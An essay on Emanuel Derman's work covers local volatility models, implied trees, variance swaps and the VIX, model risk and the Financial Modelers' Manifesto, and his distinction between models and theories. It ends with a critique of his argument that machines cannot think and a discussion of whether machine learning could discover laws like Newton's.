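*The Local Volatility Surface* (Derman, Kani and Zou, 1996) compares local volatilities to forward interest rates. A one-year yield of 10% and a two-year yield of 11% imply a rate of about 12% for the second year, because the two-year yield is roughly the average of the two annual rates. Similarly, an option's implied volatility is roughly the average of the local volatilities between today's index level and the strike. Suppose the index is at 100 and implied volatility is 20% at a strike of 100 and 21% at a strike of 90. The local volatility at 100 is 20%, and the average between 100 and 90 must be 21%, so the local volatility at 90 is about 22%. Local volatility thus changes about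 twice as fast with the index level as implied volatility does with the strike. For the two-year tree above, this rule gives local volatilities of 15.6% and 23.6%, compared with 16.2% and 24.4% from the tree itself.

### Does the index follow the tree?

An implied tree is built to match today's option prices, so it can only be tested against later prices. In *Implied Volatility Functions* (1998), Dumas, Fleming and Whaley used S&P 500 options from June 1988 to December 1993. They fitted local volatility as a smooth function of index level and time, then used the fitted function to value options a week later. If the function described how the index behaves, it should still have valued them accurately, but it did no better than an ad hoc method that smooths Black-Scholes implied volatilities across strikes and expiries. Plain Black-Scholes also gave more reliable hedges than the fitted function.

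This is strong evidence against a fixed local volatility function. It is weaker evidence against the way traders use the model, since they recalibrate it daily, but the hedging result also counts against that practice.

Patrick Hagan, Deep Kumar, Andrew Lesniewski and Diana Woodward explained in 2002 why the hedges might fail. Suppose implied volatility is lowest at a strike of 100 when the price is 100. The averaging rule then puts the lowest local volatility at 100 as well. If the price rises to 110, the average for a strike of 90 is centered on 100, so the bottom of the smile moves down to 90. In the markets Hagan and his colleagues knew, the smile moved in the same direction as the price. They proposed the SABR model, in which volatility has random movements of its own.

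The objection is weaker for stock indexes, where implied volatility does tend to rise when the index falls. Derman's 1999 note *Regimes of Volatility* compares three rules for how implied volatility changes as the index moves. The table applies them to the example above, with the index falling from 100 to 90. The last column shows how many units of the index a trader who has sold a one-year call struck at 100 would hold as a hedge before the fall.

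| Rule | Implied volatility at strike 90 after the fall | Implied volatility at strike 100 after the fall | Hedge before the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky strike: each strike keeps its volatility | 21% | 20% | 0.54 |
| Sticky moneyness: volatility depends on the strike relative to the index | 20% | 19% | 0.58 |
| Sticky implied tree: local volatilities stay fixed | 22% | 21% | 0.50 |

Derman examined S&P 500 options from 1997 and 1998 and found that no rule held throughout. Sticky strike suited periods when the index stayed in a range, sticky moneyness suited steady trends, and the implied tree suited jumpy markets. A trader who always relied on the tree would therefore sometimes hold the wrong hedge.

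Some later tests favored the Derman-Kani tree. In *Pricing Options Using Implied Trees*, Lim and Zhi compared it with Black-Scholes and a generalized version of Rubinstein's tree on options on London's FTSE 100 index from January to November 1999, and it gave the smallest hedging errors. Stéphane Crépey concluded in 2004 that local volatility gives the best average hedge for equity index options. Lim and Zhi's sample covers only eleven months, against five and a half years for Dumas and colleagues, so it cannot overturn the earlier result. But these studies suggest that the model's performance depends on the market and the period.

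Neither Derman nor Dupire treated the deduced process as a reliable forecast. Dupire wrote in 1993 that the index would probably not follow it, and proposed adding standard options to the hedge so that the hedge would still work if the volatilities changed slightly. In 1998, Derman and Kani published a version of their tree in which the local volatilities change randomly.

Local volatility has a more lasting weakness with contracts that depend on future smiles. An example is a forward-start option, whose strike is set at whatever level the index has reached in a year's time. In a local volatility model, the smile a year from now is usually flatter than today's, and nothing in the market requires that. Banks therefore turned to local-stochastic volatility models, which Alexander Lipton, another physicist turned quant, counts himself among the inventors of. In these models, volatility is L(S,t)√v,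 where v is a variance that moves randomly and L is an adjustment that depends on the index level S and the date t. The model matches today's option prices if, at every level and date,

L²(S,t) × (average of v when the index is at S) = σ²(S,t)

where σ is Dupire's local volatility. If the local volatility at 90 is 22% and v averages 0.04 there, L must be 1.1. The average itself depends on L, so the equation is awkward to solve. In 2012 Julien Guyon and Pierre Henry-Labordère showed how to do it by simulating thousands of paths together and estimating the average from those near each level. The newer models thus still need the local volatilities that Derman, Kani and Dupire showed how to extract.

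Derman told *Risk* that he and Kani had hoped for something like the next Black-Scholes equation. In 2002 he judged that the model "provides insight but it's not the perfect solution". Practitioners nevertheless adopted it widely. Lyuu (2023) quotes Derman's 2016 textbook with Michael Miller: "Right or wrong, local volatility models have become popular and ubiquitous".

### Variance swaps and the VIX

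The group's other lasting contribution concerned trading volatility directly. An investor who expects turbulence can buy an option, but the option becomes less sensitive to volatility as the index moves away from the strike. A variance swap avoids this by paying the difference between the index's actual variance over a period and a level agreed at the start.

Kresimir Demeterfi, Derman, Michael Kamal and Joseph Zou explained how to price the contract in *More Than You Ever Wanted to Know About Volatility Swaps* (1999). A trader buys options at every strike, in amounts proportional to 1/K², so that an option struck at 80 gets 1.56 times the weight of one struck at 100. The total then has the same sensitivity to variance wherever the index goes. With a zero interest rate, the fair level of variance over T years is

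(2/T) × (sum of option prices, each divided by K²)

The sum uses puts below the current index level and calls above it, and it becomes an integral when strikes are continuous. Unlike the implied tree, this result requires no assumption about how volatility behaves, only that the index does not jump. Anthony Neuberger, and later Peter Carr and Dilip Madan, had already published the core of the argument, but the Goldman paper made it accessible to traders.

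In 2003 the Chicago Board Options Exchange, working with Goldman Sachs, rebuilt its VIX volatility index on this formula. The original 1993 VIX averaged Black-Scholes implied volatilities from a few S&P 100 options with strikes near the index level. The new version applies the 1/K² weights to S&P 500 options over a wide range of strikes, takes the square root and gives volatility over the next 30 days as an annualized percentage.

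### Firm-wide risk and retirement

Goldman made Derman a managing director in 1997. In 2000 he left Quantitative Strategies for the firm-wide risk department, which measured the exposures of all the trading desks together. The International Association of Financial Engineers named him Financial Engineer of the Year for 2000, an award Black had received in 1994. Derman retired from Goldman in June 2002, and later that year *Risk* put both him and Dupire in its Hall of Fame.

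## Columbia, the books, and Derman's views on models and machines, 1996–2026

### Teaching quants

In January 2003 Derman began teaching a course on the volatility smile at Columbia. He directed the university's financial engineering program, a master's degree for future quants, from that year until 2023. For part of this time he was also a partner and head of risk management at Prisma Capital Partners, which invested its clients' money in hedge funds. A 2011 paper listed on Derman's website found that no single hedge protected such portfolios from large losses in every crisis. Trend-following and macro funds would have helped in long declines, while gold and oil helped only occasionally.

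Derman is now a professor emeritus. Columbia gave a dinner for him and five other retired professors in May 2024, according to Columbia Engineering's *Celebrating Our Retiring Faculty*. Some introductions are out of date. The host of Fat Tony's Podcast still called him the program's director in *Emanuel Derman*, an episode recorded in early 2025.

Derman disliked the way most of his field taught option pricing, and complained of its "unfortunate strain of pedantry". His main target was the martingale, a random process whose average future value always equals its current value. In the earlier example of a stock that stands at 100 and will go to 110 or 90, replication values the call at 5. The martingale method instead uses the odds that make the stock's average future price equal 100, which here are even, to average the call's payoffs of 10 and 0. This also gives 5, but it does not show that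 the trader must hold half a share, and in continuous time it needs much harder mathematics. Derman reluctantly favored teaching it because other quants talk that way. He undersells it a little, since averaging over simulated paths is often the only practical way to value a payoff that depends on the whole path of a price.

In a March 2026 interview on the unSILOed Podcast (*Episode 631*), Derman said that students should know enough of the history of finance "to be able to back off a little" and look at what they are doing. He felt that programs were increasingly concentrating on mathematics and behavioral psychology.

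In the 2025 seminar paper *Beyond Mont Pèlerin*, Karayiannides places Derman in a group of South Africans with scientific training who later taught finance at leading American universities. Karayiannides argues that the group, through its students, shaped how private finance understood its role before and after the 2008 crisis.

Derman also reached people outside the classroom through his books. *My Life as a Quant* (2004) is a memoir of his move from physics to Wall Street. *The Volatility Smile* (2016), written with Michael Miller, is a textbook on options theory. *Brief Hours and Weeks* (2025) describes his childhood in Cape Town's Polish-Jewish community. His other book, *Models.Behaving.Badly* (2011), grew out of an argument about models that he began at Goldman.

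### From "Model Risk" to the Manifesto

Derman published "Model Risk" in 1996, while running Quantitative Strategies. *Model Risk and Its Control* (Kato and Yoshiba, 2000) lists the seven kinds of error he identified. His work at Goldman provides examples of several of these errors.

- **Modeling does not apply.** The price may depend on something no equation can represent, such as a political decision.
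- **The model is wrong.** Treating a bond as if it were a stock is an example.
- **The model is right but the solution is wrong.** The old bond-option model's mistake with accrued interest was of this kind.
- **The model is right but someone misuses it.** A trader might use a one-factor interest-rate model to value an option on the gap between long and short rates.
- **The approximation is poor.** A tree may have too few steps.
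- **The software or hardware has bugs.** Both of the hedging simulations that briefly excited Fischer Black had them.
- **The data are unstable.** Last year's volatility may not hold this year.

Derman thought that eliminating all seven would still not make a model safe, because people will use it in ways its creator never imagined. He also thought the danger grew with the model's complexity.

Kato and Yoshiba describe a case, drawn from press reports, of a financial institution that traded caps on German mark interest rates but could see market volatilities for only a few strikes. For strikes far from current rates, its model used the volatility of the nearest quoted strike, which ignores the smile. Some dealers noticed before the institution did that the model's values differed from market prices. They traded these caps aggressively and built up profits that existed only in the institution's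 own valuations. When the institution corrected the model, it reported a loss of several tens of billions of yen.

In *The Principles & Practice of Verifying Derivative Prices*, Derman concluded that "there is no correct model" for derivatives, because any model simplifies a market that may behave in more complicated ways. He recommended building each security's value from others that are one level simpler and easier to trade, for example valuing a stock option from stocks and bonds, and an exotic option from standard options.

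The 2008 financial crisis gave the argument a much larger audience. Derman and Paul Wilmott, a quant who runs a website for the profession, completed the Financial Modelers' Manifesto on January 7, 2009. The actuaries' magazine Risk Management (2009) reprinted it. The manifesto's chief example of bad modeling was the collateralized debt obligation (CDO), which pools mortgages or other loans and sells the income in layers. The safest layer loses money only after the other layers have been wiped out.

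Suppose two loans each have a 10% chance of default, and the safe layer loses money only if both default. The chance of that is 1% if the defaults are independent and 10% if they always happen together. CDO models used one number, the default correlation, to represent the relationships among thousands of mortgages, so a bad guess at that number could make a dangerous security look safe.

Derman and Wilmott wanted to keep using models. They held up Black-Scholes as "a model for models", since a trader can use it to work out how to manufacture an option and what the ingredients cost, much as one might price a can of fruit salad from the fruit, sugar, labor and transportation. The real market violates the model's assumptions, but a trader knows what they are and can adjust. The manifesto ends with an oath that opens with the admission "I didn't make the world, and it doesn't satisfy my equations."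 In the oath, modelers promise to state their assumptions and to give no false comfort about accuracy.

Derman told a conference, which *Risk* covered in *Quant Congress*, that models were not solely to blame for the crisis. That is fair, but it exposes a weakness in the oath. The mark-cap dealers understood their model's flaw and traded on it, so a fuller statement of assumptions would not have stopped them.

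### Models, theories and intuition

In *Models.Behaving.Badly*, Derman explains why finance cannot work like physics. Johnston, summarizing the book in *Why do some models behave badly?*, writes that a superficial resemblance between the two fields' equations had caused confusion in the financial industry. On the *Fat Tony's* podcast, Derman put it this way: "the syntax is the same, but the semantics isn't."

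The book's central distinction is between theories, which describe the world in its own terms, and models, which compare something with a better-understood thing that it partly resembles. CFA Institute (2012) describes this as the difference between what something is and what it is like. Treating the atomic nucleus as a vibrating drop of liquid is a model, because physicists know that it is not one. James Clerk Maxwell first used flowing fluids as an analogy for electricity and magnetism, but the equations he published in 1865 need no fluid, and Derman counts them as a theory. He also counts the Standard Model of particle physics as a theory, despite its name.

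Financial models have a more modest purpose. In *Metaphors, Models & Theories*, Derman compares them to pricing a seven-room apartment on Park Avenue from the price of a two-room apartment in Battery Park City. If the small apartment has 800 square feet and costs $800,000, the implied price is $1,000 per square foot. A 3,000-square-foot apartment should then cost about $3 million, before adjustments for location and view. One can make this estimate without believing that square feet are really interchangeable. Implied volatility, like the price per square foot, is calibrated from something that trades often and then used in the model to price something that does not.

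By these definitions, Newton's laws are a theory because they relate force, mass and acceleration directly, without comparing a planet to anything else. They are slightly wrong, since Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than they predict, a difference that Einstein's general relativity later explained. Derman does not think this error makes them a model. In the March 2026 interview, he said that physicists who see only a difference of degree between theories and models "confuse accuracy with point of view".

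Black-Scholes is a model because it compares a stock price to smoke spreading through air. Unlike smoke, a stock can fall 20% in a day and responds to what people think of it. The analogy covers only part of Black-Scholes, because replicating an option is plain arithmetic when the stock has only two possible future prices. The comparison with smoke enters when the modeler specifies how the stock can move.

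Physicists have objected to Derman's distinction between theories and models. When he gave a talk at Santa Fe, by his account, they "beat me up" and told him that what he called a theory was just another model. He replies that physicists do not behave that way when they are looking for a theory, because they feel they are looking for the truth. His reply concerns their motives, but the objection was about their results. Newton's gravity is a force that acts instantly across empty space, and general relativity contains no such force. If a theory is a description of what something is, Newton was wrong about what gravity is, and better accuracy alone would not have fixed that.

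The distinction is more convincing as a warning about markets. Unlike planets, whose orbits don't change when astronomers publish a theory, traders change their behavior when they adopt a model. Before the 1987 crash, many funds protected themselves by selling stock-index futures as prices fell, which is the Black-Scholes method of replicating a put. Their selling made the fall worse, and the volatility smile appeared afterward. In 2026 Derman still held that one should push a model as far as possible but "stop short of hubris". He told the unSILOed Podcast that a model's builder should tell its users where it is likely to fail.

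Derman ranks intuition above both models and theories. By intuition he means the insight that comes after a long struggle with a subject, when the person who understands merges with the thing understood. He quotes Maxwell's suspicion that André-Marie Ampère found his law of electric currents by some unrecorded route, built a perfect proof later, and then "removed all traces of the scaffolding". This history is plausible, but it doesn't show that intuition is a reliable source of knowledge, since a false intuition can feel the same as a true one. Johannes Kepler was as sure that the planets' orbits nested among the five regular solids as he was of his laws of planetary motion.

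### The argument that machines do not think

Derman wrote a text generator long before he wrote about artificial intelligence. During a student summer job at the University of Cape Town, he programmed the mainframe to plot nuclear data and then, secretly, to combine melancholy words at random into poems. Karayiannides quotes him as aiming for "drearily sad love poetry".

In 2015 the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. The argument of Derman (2015), in *I Think That Machines Can't Think*, runs as follows:

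1. A machine is a small part of the physical world that people or animals have arranged for a purpose. Once they set it going, deterministic laws that we already understand make it do something they find useful.
2. A machine is therefore a material thing, and it owes its status as a machine to the point of view of a mind.
3. Mental facts need mental explanations, and material facts need material ones. Derman takes this rule from the philosopher Stuart Hampshire's reading of Spinoza. People say that they blushed because they were embarrassed, but a strict follower of Spinoza would not. Embarrassment is the mental description and blushing is the physical one, and neither causes the other.
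4. As long as Derman understands the material explanation of a machine's behavior, he will say that it does not think.

He admits that he would have to change his view if someone convincingly showed that matter causes mind or that mind causes matter. He writes that his view is so far "just a matter of faith".

In *An eagerness to impart unnecessary information*, a column for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, Derman traces this faith to an evening in Oxford in 1975, when he was reading the Austrian mystic Rudolf Steiner. He was struck by the idea that the mental world is "a primitive rather than a derivative", meaning that nothing more basic produces it. He later found the same idea in Spinoza, and it left him irritated with neuroscientists who equate pictures of chemicals glowing in the brain with thoughts.

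The fourth step does not follow from the third. Spinoza's rule forbids using the physics of a blush to explain embarrassment, but it does not imply that a person feels nothing if the blush can be fully explained physically. On Derman's own account, mind and matter are two aspects of one substance, so a thing can have both a full material description and a mental one. Spinoza went further and held that all things are animate to some degree. Derman's conclusion needs the extra premise that whatever we understand materially has no mental side. Under that premise, if neuroscientists one day explained a brain completely, its owner would no longer have a mind, even though nothing in the brain had changed.

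If Derman answered that a brain is not a machine because nobody arranged it for a purpose, his claim that machines cannot think would rest only on his definition of a machine. If engineers assembled an exact copy of a living brain, the original would think and the copy would not, though they would differ only in their history.

The physicist Sean Carroll answered the same Edge question the opposite way. In *We Are All Machines That Think*, Carroll (2015) argues that physics has a complete list of the particles and forces that make up the matter around us, living or not, which leaves no room for a special life force. Neuroscientists also keep connecting thoughts to events in the brain, so he concludes that human beings are machines that think. Derman could accept the list of particles, since he does not propose any extra force. Carroll uses "machine" to mean any physical system, while Derman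 means one that somebody built for a use. Still, Carroll's position is easier to defend, because it does not make thinking depend on how much an observer knows.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make that dependence a problem. Their engineers know every arithmetic operation involved but often cannot explain why the model produces one answer and not another. If knowing the arithmetic counts as understanding the machine, Derman's argument implies that the machine does not think, but by the same standard, knowing the chemistry of nerve cells should count as understanding a brain. If he requires an explanation of the particular answer, his condition is not met, and the argument does not settle whether the machine thinks.

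His remarks on these systems have been more casual. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he tweeted that he would regard it as a "parlor trick" for now. On the Fat Tony's Podcast in 2025, he said its makers were vastly overselling it, but he was somewhat impressed by what he had heard of AI reading X-rays and CT scans. He was skeptical of AI discovering new things and added that this "may be wishful thinking". Derman does not appear to have taken a public position on AI risk or regulation.

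### Could regression have found Newton's law?

Derman argues for his skepticism about discovery more carefully in an essay on Newton, *The Limitations of Machine Learning in Finding the Laws of Nature*. People had told him that a machine learning program could have found the law of gravitation, F = GmM/r², by regression (fitting a formula to data). They imagined Newton placing masses at various distances and measuring the force between them. Derman replies that Newton could not have done this, because the force between small masses was far too weak to measure at the time. Newton started from Kepler's laws of planetary motion and had to invent both a law of force and a separate law of motion (F = ma), then work out their joint consequences and show that these matched Kepler's laws.

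Kepler's third law shows where regression stops. It relates a planet's period T, the time it takes to go around the sun, to its distance r from the sun:

T² = kr³, where k is the same for every planet

Saturn is 9.54 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, and its year is 29.5 times as long, which is 9.54 to the power 1.5. Given a table of distances and periods, a program could find that exponent in an instant. For a circular orbit, the next step is short. A planet moving in a circle accelerates toward the center at 4π²r/T², and substituting Kepler's law gives

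a = 4π²/(kr²)

This is the inverse-square law. The algebra takes one line, but only for someone who already thinks that a planet circling at constant speed is accelerating and that its acceleration measures a force. Neither idea is in the table. Kepler had to calculate even the distances from angles seen from a moving Earth.

Derman exaggerates when he writes that Newton "did no experiments". The *Principia* reports pendulum tests showing that gravity pulls on different materials in proportion to their mass. Newton also checked his law against the moon's motion. The moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's center as an apple is, and it falls toward the Earth with about 1/3,600 of the apple's acceleration.

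Researchers have since automated part of the job. Nemenman (2020) describes a lively field that tries to infer equations from data, and *Uncovering the limits of model discovery* reports that programs can recover a simple true formula when the data contain little noise, but cannot always do so. In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on 30 years of solar system motions, searched for a formula that matched the forces it had learned, and obtained Newton's law of gravitation. Derman had called finding Newton's laws by regression "a wild fantasy", which was too strong for the law of gravitation. But Lemos and colleagues had built into the network Newton's second and third laws of motion, which Newton had to invent himself.

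The AI systems of 2026 can do far more than fit curves. They prove new theorems and carry out research calculations in theoretical physics, which answers Derman's doubt that AI would discover new things.

Derman's claim about laws of nature is narrower and has held up better. In such proofs and calculations, AI works out the consequences of definitions and laws that people have already written down. That is a large part of what Newton did, but AI does not have to supply the laws.

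Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that would require this, in which a system trained only on what was known in 1911 would try to derive general relativity. By then Einstein had published special relativity and had argued that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and astronomers had known about Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds for decades. The system would still have to conceive of gravity as the curvature of space and time and find the equations for it. Fitting the data would not be enough. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall accounted for Mercury's orbit by changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016, but the moon's motion later ruled that out.
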